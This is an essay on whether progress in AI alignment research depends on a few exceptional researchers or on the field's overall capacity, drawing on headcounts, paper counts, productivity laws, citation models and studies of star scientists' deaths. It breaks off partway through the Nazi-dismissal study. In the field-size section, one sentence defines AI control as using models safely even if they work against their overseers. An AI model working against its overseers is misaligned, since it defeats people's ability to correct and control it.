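# Does Alignment Research Depend on Rare Individuals or on the Capacity of the Field?

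## The question, its two traditions and the size of the field

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the technical core of AI safety research, a wider field that also covers testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from attackers, and law and policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research also do this work, as do government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A few people work alone, often on grants.

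People in the field disagree about what limits its progress. Some think that a handful of exceptional researchers supply the ideas that matter. Others think that ideas arrive once there is enough field capacity, meaning trained researchers together with the mentors, money, computing power and institutions that let them work. Part of the trouble is that the first camp often runs together three separate claims:

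1. Concentration: a few people produce most of the output.
2. Irreplaceability: without those people, the results would have come much later or never.
3. Headcount: adding more people does not speed progress.

A researcher can produce much of a field's output without being irreplaceable. Suppose a field published 100 papers in ten years, and one researcher, Ada, wrote 50 of them. Suppose also that a rival was working on each of her problems and would have finished a month after she did. Without Ada, the field would have ended up with the same 50 papers, each a month later. Another researcher, Ben, wrote only two papers, but both were on a question that nobody else would have taken up for another five years.

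Ada and Ben differ in counterfactual delay, which is how much later a result would have been found had its discoverer not worked on it. Ada's absence would delay 50 papers by one month each, or 50 paper-months in total, while Ben's would delay two papers by 60 months each, or 120 paper-months. If the papers are equally valuable, losing Ben should set the field back more than twice as much as losing Ada, although she published 25 times as many papers.

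This is a little too simple, because it assumes that Ada's rivals had already spent the time needed to write her paper. If a rival must drop another project to write it, that work is delayed, and Ada's absence sets research back by more than a month per paper. How much a month matters also depends on when somebody needs the result. A month hardly matters for most theorems, but it could matter a good deal to a company that wants a safety method before it releases a particular model.

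The headcount claim is also separate, because whether rare genius matters doesn't settle whether the field should grow. Ben may be the only person who would have asked the question, but answering it may still take forty people two years of experiments, or eighty people one year if their work adds up in the way that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls stacking. Conversely, in a field where everyone is interchangeable but each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, new recruits would mostly have nothing to do.

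### Two traditions

The English scientist Francis Galton gave the heroic view its first statistical treatment in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He looked up the relatives of eminent judges, statesmen, commanders, scientists, poets and others, and found that eminence was far more common among their sons and brothers than among more distant relatives. He concluded that people inherit exceptional ability, and argued that such ability usually overcomes social obstacles, so a high reputation is a reasonable sign of it. But a judge's son also inherits a name and connections, and family trees alone can't separate their effects from those of inherited ability. A more important limitation here is that, even if Galton was right about inheritance, his evidence concerns who becomes eminent, not whether somebody else would have made the same discoveries a little later.

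The rival tradition centres on that question. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that a population's inherited ability barely changes over a few generations while the pace of invention changes enormously, so the difference must come from the accumulated stock of knowledge and tools. Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, took the argument further. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) describes Merton's version and how it drew on Francis Bacon, who thought of discoveries as "births of time" that follow once the necessary conditions are in place. Merton used records of multiples, discoveries that two or more people or groups make independently, and proposed that every discovery is a potential multiple. On this view, singletons, discoveries with only one known independent discoverer,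 are the cases that need explaining.

Merton called this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", which is a weakness as well as a strength, because defenders can always say of a singleton that someone else was about to find it. Whitty has a related worry that the phrase "the time was ripe" can end an inquiry before it asks what exactly had ripened, and for whom. Merton did not think anyone had to choose between the two traditions, and called the choice a "false disjunction". That seems right, since Galton studied who makes discoveries and Merton studied when they get made. Ada's field fits both traditions, because one unusually productive person makes half the discoveries, but others would have made each of them without her.

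### How large the field is

The size of the field matters to this dispute because a rival can reach the same result a month later only if there are rivals working on the problem. The two main measures, the number of people and the number of papers, give very different impressions of the field's size.

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work in AI safety, and gives both results in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. The estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. McAleese estimated about 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical work, and about 1,100 for 2025, including 600 in technical work. McAleese searched for organisations, looked at their staff pages and published work, and made an informed guess at how many people at each were working on safety. The 2025 technical list has 70 entries.

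Both the growth rate and the size of the field are uncertain. A doubling in three years is about 26% a year, while the curve that McAleese fitted to the years since 2010 rises by 21% a year. The curve probably understates growth, because it gives each organisation its present staff from the year of its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010 on the curve. One person remembered at most 30 people in the entire field in 2015, against roughly 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that the curve was too high. However, the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list had missed, so some of the doubling comes from better searching rather than growth.

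The total of 600 looks low. The list has ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre put its technical staff at about 18. Revisions have also tended to raise the historical figures. One reader inferred from this that the true current total could be 50 to 100% higher, or between 900 and 1,200.

A later headcount covers companies only. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had listed 15 technical safety researchers a few months earlier. The two were probably counting different jobs, since hiring is unlikely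 to explain so large a gap, and Mentat objects that Olson's figure has no clear definition. Olson's total is best read as a loose upper limit on the number of alignment researchers at the four companies.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers instead. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

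| Conference year | Classed as AI safety | Share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's technical headcount doubled, while the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold. Some of that rise is explained by the conferences growing about two and a half times, but safety's share of accepted papers also rose sixfold.

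The mismatch arises mainly because most of the new papers come from people whom a count of safety organisations leaves out. The team behind the paper count searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the papers' full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had backing from a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve did. The number of papers with such backing grew thirtyfold, while the number without it rose from 4 to 804. The team thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, far too few to change this pattern.

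McAleese suspected something like this, writing in the comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that academic safety work has probably grown faster than the new organisations. *You should go to ML conferences* describes parts of alignment as "completely mainstream" and estimates that about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML went to work relevant to safety or alignment. A university researcher who spends one project in three on stopping users from tricking chatbots into harmful answers will be included in the paper count but probably not in McAleese's count.

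The two measures also capture different kinds of work. The largest topics among the conference papers are interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model (657 papers), alignment training (457), and adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model (298). AI control, the attempt to use models safely even if they are working against their overseers, has nine papers, although Redwood Research, with about ten people on McAleese's list, specialises in it. Safety organisations publish a lot of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts, which a count of conference papers misses. Some of the growth in conference papers may come from groups submitting results that they would previously have posted online, and the conference data can't separate this from new research.

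A looser definition gives a much larger count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, counts 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one American author between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *AI safety* reports that these make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers in the same years, roughly a hundredth as many. Headcounts and broad article counts probably both underrepresent China, because ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* omits articles without English titles or abstracts, and a reader of McAleese's list pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

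The irreplaceability claim depends on how many people could have produced a given result. This varies a great deal within the field, so no single total is quite the right measure. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field from 2005 to June 2026, distinguishes 18 research directions. McAleese's 600 people would average about 33 per direction, but the distribution is very uneven. The groups that McAleese files under interpretability have about 120 people between them, while those still active in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, have eight. One departure from agent foundations therefore removes an eighth of the listed staff. This makes a long counterfactual delay more plausible there than in interpretability but doesn't establish one, because a mathematician from outside might have picked up the same problem.

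### The decisions at stake

Funders, companies and training programmes already act on some answer to these questions, even if they haven't stated it. The answer most directly affects whom they look for. If a few people are irreplaceable and others can recognise them early, a programme should spend heavily on finding them and freeing their time. If they are irreplaceable but nobody can identify them early, the same belief supports nearly the opposite policy of giving many people a chance and seeing who turns out to matter.

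How many people to train depends more on the headcount claim. History gives little guidance about the right number. McAleese offers two extremes for comparison, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 FTEs and the law of gravitation with one, and thinks that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* leans the other way. Given how fast the literature is growing, it favours putting more effort into the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, "rather than only increasing the raw count of papers and researchers". That may be right, but the growth figures alone don't establish it, because a count of papers doesn't show how many of the 804 without a tracked backer advanced alignment, or whether the next thousand would.

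Concentrated output is often taken as a reason to give large grants to the most productive people, but as Ada's case shows, the funder can end up paying for results that would have come a month later anyway. Funding Ben would do more, but it means paying for work on a question while nobody else is interested in it. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, money and research attention have rarely moved together in this field, and one has tended to trail the other by years. A funder who waits for a direction to become popular will mostly be choosing among researchers who already have many rivals.

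## How unequally research output is spread, and whether ability or luck explains it

Of the three claims about rare researchers, the claim that output is concentrated is the easiest to check, because it only requires counting who wrote what. Such counts have found very unequal output in many fields, though the degree of inequality varies from count to count. They don't show what causes it. Prolific people may be better at research, or early luck may have brought them money and attention.

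### How many people write half the papers

The statistician Alfred Lotka made the best-known count of papers per scientist in 1926. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) describes his data, which covered chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916 and physicists listed in a chronology of their subject. Lotka found that the number of people with k papers was about 1/k² of the number with one. So if 100 people have one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. The fractions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to about 1.645, so authors with a single paper should make up 1/1.645 of the total, or 61%. In Lotka's data they made up about 60%. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large values make up much of the total.

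The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule in 1963. Under Price's law, half the papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the field's total number of authors. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000, so output would be more concentrated in larger fields. If the law held for the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2025 estimate, about 24 of them would write half the papers.

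Under Lotka's law, the group that writes half of the papers is much larger. If 600 authors follow the law exactly, about 376 have one paper, 94 have two and 42 have three. This assumes that the most productive author has 19 papers, roughly the number at which the law predicts only one author. The top 95 then write half of the papers, and the top 24 write only 23%.

The evidence favours Lotka's law over Price's. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out exactly what distribution of papers would satisfy Price's law, and could find no real data that fitted it. Nicholls (1988) tested the law on 50 data sets, and in every one the most prolific authors, numbering the square root of the total, wrote well under half the papers. In Lotka's own data on chemists, they wrote less than 20%. In other studies that Nicholls cited, the most prolific 15% or so of authors wrote half the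 papers, which would be 90 people out of 600. Nicholls also found that an exponent of about 2.5 fitted the sciences better than Lotka's 2, which makes prolific authors even rarer.

Polish data suggest more concentration than this, though less than Price expected. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, studied the most productive scientists in Poland from 1992 to 2021. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) describes a "10/50 rule", in which 10% of scientists produce half of the national output. The top tenth's share has been stable over time, though it rose after 2010 in physics, energy and engineering. Both studies give more weight to papers in prestigious journals, where the top scientists do especially well, so a plain count of papers would probably show less inequality.

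| Rule or finding | Share of authors who produce half | People out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Price's law | 4% | 24 |
| Polish science, weighted by journal prestige | 10% | 60 |
| Lotka's law, exponent 2 | 16% | 95 |
| Lotka's law, exponent 2.5 | 24% | 145 |

Both laws have turned up in discussions of alignment. When McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked on AI safety, a reader applied Price's law and suggested that 20 of them might be making half of the contributions. Others inferred that if the number of researchers grows exponentially, their total output will grow only linearly, but a commenter pointed out that the square root of an exponential curve is still exponential, with half the growth rate. Price's law also describes only how a total divides among people, not how large the total is. One writer who had used Price's law later found Nicholls's results, decided that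 the law was false and rewrote the passage around Lotka's. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats differences in performance as important and underappreciated, but also as "often oversold".

None of these rules clearly applies to McAleese's 600 people. Lotka counted everybody who had published, including students who wrote one paper and left. A count of full-time equivalents mostly leaves such people out, which should make output more equal among those it includes. The rules are better suited to everyone who has ever written a paper on alignment, a much larger group whose size nobody knows.

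### Small advantages that multiply

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for the skew in research output. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, describes how Shockley collected publication and patent counts from laboratories and university departments. The counts followed a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms formed a bell curve. Most researchers produced little, and a few produced an enormous amount.

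Shockley compared publishing a paper to clearing eight hurdles in a row. A researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist in making the changes the journal requires. Failing at any one means no paper, so the chance of publishing is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle.

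For example, suppose an ordinary researcher clears each of the eight hurdles 60% of the time. The chance of clearing all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so 1,000 attempts lead to about 17 papers. With the same number of attempts, a researcher who clears each hurdle 80% of the time publishes 168 papers, and one who clears each hurdle 90% of the time publishes 430. The last researcher is one and a half times as likely as the ordinary one to clear each hurdle, but publishes more than 25 times as many papers. The bell curve appears because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

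If Shockley is right, a huge gap in output doesn't require a huge gap in any one ability, and it has little to do with ideas, since only the first hurdle is thinking of a problem and the last two are largely about coping with rejection. One serious weakness is also enough to ruin an otherwise excellent record. Someone who clears seven hurdles 90% of the time but the last only 5% gets 24 papers from 1,000 attempts, barely more than the ordinary researcher.

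A reader of the blog post pointed out that collaborators can cover for each other's weaknesses. If the person in the last example teams up with someone who reliably gets papers published, their output rises from 24 papers to 430. In that case, the apparent shortage of exceptional individuals is partly a shortage of colleagues, which is a matter of field capacity. This only works if the skills are separate. If the same people tend to be good at all eight, partners with complementary strengths will be harder to find, and output will be spread even more unequally.

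Shockley concluded that managers who wanted the most output for their money should hire the best researchers, even at much higher salaries, because these researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100% more than average while producing ten times as much or more. They are much less of a bargain if most of their papers, like Ada's, would soon have appeared anyway.

### Citations as Q times luck

Counting papers gives a minor note the same weight as a major discovery. Counting how often later papers cite each one partly corrects for this. It also lets researchers examine whether successful scientists do well consistently or have each written one lucky paper.

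Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to answer this by studying the careers of 2,887 physicists. From the 236,884 people who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, they selected those with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers and at least one paper every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received in its first ten years.

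The team first looked at where each physicist's most-cited paper came in the sequence of their papers. It was equally likely to come anywhere, which the team calls the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they published most in those years. The timing looked the same when the team randomly shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers.

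*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirmed the rule for several groups of scientists but found that it failed for tenure-track faculty, whose incentives change sharply when they get a permanent post. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a fixed level of ability also can't capture how impact changes within a career, because people have runs of unusually successful work.

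Sinatra and colleagues then asked whether chance alone could explain the differences between physicists. In their first model, everybody's papers draw citations from the same distribution, and physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model didn't fit the data, since physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have a better top paper, and the top papers of prolific physicists didn't follow the predicted pattern.

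Their second model adds one number for each scientist:

citations = Q × p

The potential of a project, p, is a matter of luck, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. Each scientist has a fixed Q factor, and a paper's citations equal Q times p. A project with a potential of 10 becomes a paper with 30 citations if the physicist's Q is 3 and 15 if it is 1.5.

To estimate Q, the team averaged the logarithms of a physicist's citation counts, subtracted the average logarithm of p (0.92 in this sample) and converted the result back from logarithms. The use of logarithms stops a single hit from dominating. Suppose one physicist has five papers with 10 citations each, and another has four papers with two citations and one with 1,000. The first has 50 citations and a Q of about 4.0, while the second has 1,008 citations and a Q of about 2.8. (Five papers are far too few for a reliable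 estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for longer careers.)

The model fits the physicists well. It reproduces how citations to a physicist's top paper rise with the number of papers they write and with the average success of their other papers. Q also appears to be stable. The team compared Q between the first and second halves of the papers of 823 physicists who each had at least 50, and for 95% of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce.

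According to the model, a physicist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before one is likely to reach 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes the same number should get about 250 citations for the best one. Doubling their output would add about seven citations to the first physicist's top paper and more than 50 to the second's. The team also used each physicist's first 20 papers to forecast their h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. After 40 papers, 71% of physicists were within two standard deviations of the forecast, though the result is less impressive because the first 20 papers are half of the 40.

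For any one paper, though, p matters much more than Q. The variance of the logarithm of p is 0.93 and that of Q is 0.21, so p accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers. A physicist one standard deviation above average has about 1.6 times the typical Q, while a project one standard deviation above average has 2.6 times the typical p. Luck largely averages out over a long career, and across 100 papers the variance due to p falls to 0.0093, less than a twentieth of the variance due to Q. One famous result is therefore weak evidence that something about the author, or the author's circumstances, is different, and a long run of well-cited papers is much stronger evidence.

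*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to over four million people in 28 kinds of career across film, music, books and science. It used play counts for songs and the number of ratings for films and books instead of citations. In every field, p accounted for slightly more than half of the variation. Among the sciences it describes, p's share ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy.

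These figures are far below the 82% for the physicists. A likely reason is that the earlier sample included only people who had stayed in the same discipline for 20 years. If people with a low Q tend to leave, those who remain will be more alike, and luck will account for a larger share of the differences between them. The share of luck therefore depends on whom the sample includes, and it would be a mistake to apply either number to alignment.

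Calling p luck and Q ability is also a stretch. The model only separates what varies between one person's papers from what stays the same. If a researcher deliberately writes one ambitious paper and 19 routine ones, the success of the ambitious one goes into p. The benefit of a famous supervisor or a well-equipped laboratory goes into Q if it lasts for a whole career. Sinatra and colleagues accept the second point, noting that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something other than ability, and that they don't know how much Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community.

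### Whether reputation could produce the same pattern

The main rival explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early recognition brings resources and attention, which bring more recognition, regardless of ability. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, show that this process can make citation counts very unequal even when everybody is equally able. In their model, each citation a paper receives makes another more likely. In a simple version, a paper with one citation has a 1 in 2 chance of getting no more, a paper with two has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Half of all papers then stop at one citation, but one in 100 reaches 100 citations and one in 1,000 reaches 1,000.

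Klebanov and Kuvaeva show that chance can produce a heavy tail in citation counts, but not that it produces the one we see, so their conclusion that the counts seem "meaningless" as a measure of scientific value goes too far. Their model also treats each paper separately, so it can't explain why the same people keep writing highly cited papers, which is what Q was introduced to explain.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) addresses this problem. Simkin and a co-author had previously used the spread of identical misprints in references to estimate that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. In a simple copying model, papers with many citations attract more, but no author does consistently well. Simkin therefore added reputation to the model, so that the chance of someone copying a citation to a paper rises with the logarithm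 of the total citations its author already has.

The simulation has 1,000 scientists of equal ability, each with 25 papers. In the first round, citations go to papers at random. In each later round, which stands for about six months, 90% of citations are copied from the round before and 10% are scientists citing themselves. After 20 rounds, or ten years, Simkin looked at the 25 most-cited papers out of the 25,000. If citations were purely random, the chance that some scientist would have three of these papers would be about 0.2%. In the simulation, this happened more than half the time. The simulated results also looked much like the physicists' data when plotted the same way. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had drawn the prediction of their chance-only model incorrectly in one comparison. After the correction, the Q model still did better, but by much less.

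So the overall pattern of citations can't settle whether Q is ability, but timing might help. If reputation explains most of the differences in citations, papers that follow a big success should do better than those before it, since their author is now famous. Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise. Simkin's simulation can't test this, because every scientist in it publishes all 25 papers at the start. The physicists' data therefore count against an explanation in which fame builds up over a career, but not against one in which some people have an advantage from the beginning and keep it.

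Simkin's other objection is that Q may not measure the quality of the work. Sinatra and colleagues had reported that Q was better than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers at identifying Nobel laureates. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, accepts this ranking but argues that even the best of these measures is poor. Simkin couldn't get the underlying numbers, so he read them off the published graphs and estimated that the sample had 25 laureates and about 2,890 other scientists. Only five of the top 25 scientists by Q are laureates, and the list has to extend to the top 759 to include all 25 laureates. The correlation between being in the top 25 and having won the prize is 0.19, and the highest correlation Simkin found for any cut-off was 0.27.

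Laureates make up less than 1% of the sample but 20% of the 25 physicists with the highest Q, so a physicist in that group is about 23 times as likely to have a Nobel Prize as one chosen at random. But anyone who had picked those 25 as future laureates would have been wrong about 20 of them. The prize is also an imperfect test of Q, because it rewards particular discoveries and Q is designed to ignore a single great one.

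Simkin suggests that Q might be closer to a talent for marketing, and cites millions of book ratings on Goodreads, where the correlation between how many people rated a book and how highly they rated it was only 0.02. The comparison with science is rather weak, since readers can't test a novel by repeating an experiment. The evidence from mathematics is more relevant. Only six of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, is missing. But Simkin also points out that fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on the list, so the prize-winners do far better than chance. Citations seem to be a real but very noisy measure of quality.

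### Applicants just above and below the line

A better way to study cumulative advantage is to compare people who were almost equal until one got lucky. Grant competitions offer many such cases, because applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff often have nearly identical scores.

Bol and colleagues compared narrow winners and narrow losers of a Dutch grant for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research money as the losers. They were also 47% more likely to become full professors. According to the review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the funding gap arose because the winners had more resources to put into further applications and many losers stopped applying.

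This is strong evidence for cumulative advantage in money and jobs, but the evidence about research is more mixed. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of applicants in Britain, also found that those who won funding went on to receive more research income. It found no other difference in academic output overall, although women who won gained more citations and influence than women who didn't.

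In the United States, applicants who narrowly missed funding later did better than those who narrowly won it. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared applicants who scored within five points of the funding line and stayed active in research. Over the next ten years, a near miss raised the probability of publishing a hit paper by 6.1%, and the near-miss group's papers received almost ten more citations on average. This may be partly because the less determined near-miss applicants had left research, leaving an unusually strong group. Wang and colleagues also consider whether people learn from failure or work harder after it.

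The narrow winners pulled ahead in money but mostly not in citations. This is some evidence that early recognition isn't the main source of high citation counts, and that Q isn't just the after-effect of an early grant. But a single grant is a fairly small advantage. These studies don't show what would have happened to the same people with a different supervisor or without a place at a leading laboratory, and in a young field those differences may matter more.

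### Productivity and citations in alignment

The only count of alignment output by author seems to be McAleese's from 2022. It covers six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where many researchers publish informal work. About 80 people had written one post, and Lotka's law fitted the rest with an exponent of 2.3. On this curve, about 16 people wrote two posts, six wrote three and one wrote seven. In all, roughly 110 authors would have written 170 posts, with the most prolific quarter, about 28 people, writing half of them.

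Output would probably look more concentrated over several years than over these six months, as casual contributors dropped out and regular ones kept going. Even so, the forum looks like an ordinary research field, and its output is far less concentrated than Price's law would predict. McAleese also noted that, under Lotka's law, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of posts, because the numbers of prolific and occasional authors both double. This holds only if newcomers are as varied and as able as the people already there. McAleese also warned that more posts would not necessarily mean more progress.

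Nobody appears to have published a similar count of alignment papers by author, or an estimate of Q for alignment researchers. Estimating Q would hardly be possible at the moment. The measure Sinatra and colleagues used needs ten years of citations, and most of the safety papers at the main conferences date from 2025 or 2026. Most people in the field also have far too few papers for a reliable estimate. A shorter citation window would reduce the wait, but it would favour work that others can use straight away.

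Citations would also miss some of the work, since a company may adopt a method without publishing anything about it. They also depend partly on how many people are paying attention to a topic. A paper on AI control, however good, has far fewer researchers who might cite it than a paper on interpretability, so a comparison of Q between the two areas could easily end up measuring their popularity.

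Research output is probably moderately concentrated in alignment, since it is concentrated in nearly every other field, but none of this evidence can show that the most productive people are irreplaceable. Testing that requires cases in which a leading researcher dies or leaves and others have the chance to fill the gap. Citation counts may even mislead about who would leave the largest gap. If nobody else takes up Ben's question for five years, hardly anyone will cite his two papers for the first half of the ten-year window, while Ada's rivals, who were all working on her problems, will cite her from the start.

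## What happens to a field when leading researchers leave or arrive

What happens after leading researchers leave can help show whether they are irreplaceable, but ordinary departures can be misleading. People often leave a topic because it has run out of good problems, or a laboratory because it is in trouble, so output might have fallen even if they had stayed. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a sudden death or an expulsion changes who works in a field for reasons unrelated to the research. They compare the change in output among people who lost a colleague with the change over the same years among similar people who didn't.

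These studies test the irreplaceability claim more directly than output counts do, but they don't measure counterfactual delay, because nobody can know which papers a dead scientist would have written or when someone else wrote them instead. Economists can only observe how much other people publish afterwards, and the results depend a great deal on which people they count.

### Coauthors of scientists who died suddenly

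In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of these scientists died suddenly, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The team found 5,267 coauthors of those who died on the faculty of American medical schools, and matched almost all of them with scientists who had similar careers up to the time of the death but whose elite coauthor was still alive. They weighted each paper by how often other scientists cite articles in the same journal.

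After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% compared with the matched group. Excluding joint papers with the star, it fell by 5.3%. The decline became clear only after three or four years, and output never recovered.

Broken-up teams don't seem to explain the loss, since the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier, and frequent and recent coauthors didn't lose significantly more than others. There was also little sign that stars had helped their coauthors by steering money towards them. Coauthors lost no more if they had trained in the star's laboratory or if the star had recently sat on a panel awarding government grants. The study couldn't rule out other kinds of favour, such as influence over journal editors.

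Working on similar topics made a bigger difference. The regression estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6% for the rest. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seem to have had a larger fall, though that result is only borderline significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

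The total loss is considerable. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a 5.3% fall in the papers those coauthors wrote without the star amounts to the work of about two and a half people, on top of the star's own. But the data don't show that the stars were "irreplaceable", because the study follows only people who had worked with them, and somebody else may have taken up the same questions.

### Outsiders who take up the subject

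A later study with two of the same authors, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked for those other people after the deaths of 452 elite life scientists between 1975 and 2003. The scientists' median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness, and most of the others died suddenly. The main results were similar for both groups.

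The team needed a definition of a subfield that didn't depend on who knew or cited whom. It took each paper from the last five years of the star's life on which the star was last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. It then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for "related articles", which PubMed identifies by comparing titles, abstracts and subject headings. The team counted each set of related articles as one subfield. These subfields are very narrow, and the one for a 1998 paper from the laboratory of the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz has 72 related articles. The team compared the stars' 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

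After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more, not counting the star's own papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, they would go from 11 papers to about nine, and everyone else from 89 to almost 97. The total would rise by about five papers, close to the study's direct estimate of 5.2%, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

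The 20.7% fall covers only papers in the star's subfield, whereas the 5 to 8% fall in the earlier study covers everything the coauthors published. Many coauthors may have moved to other topics instead of publishing much less.

The new papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and the increase was largest among the most-cited papers. Most of the new papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent research and mostly didn't build on the star's papers.

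Outsiders seem to have stayed away because the star was there. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on the main government grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals, so very few could have blocked anyone directly. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders don't think it worthwhile to challenge such a person. Newcomers also seem to have entered less readily where the star's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

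This is roughly what one would expect for Ada, whose subject goes on without her and may even get better papers from other people. But a star could be like Ada in one respect and like Ben in another, since the newcomers continued with the subject but largely did not take up the star's own line of work. Counting papers in the subfield can't reveal an idea that nobody pursued.

The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their extra papers in the star's subfield displaced papers they would have written on other topics. The same thing happens in Ada's example, where a rival has to drop another project to replace her. The subfield recovers, but science as a whole gets no extra papers to replace the ones the star would have written.

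Most of the star scientists had already done much of the work that made them famous before they died. Subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum grew the most after the death. A death at 61 can show whether a subject still depends on its leading scientist, but not whether the subject would have existed if that person had never entered science.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18%). *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reported that these 41 had accounted for 31% of the professors' papers in leading journals, and 47% when weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost none. When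 the education minister asked how mathematics was doing at Göttingen, David Hilbert, who had stayed there, replied that there was really none any more.

Because the losses were uneven, Waldinger could compare departments before and after 1933. He made separate comparisons for doctoral students, colleagues who stayed and whole departments.

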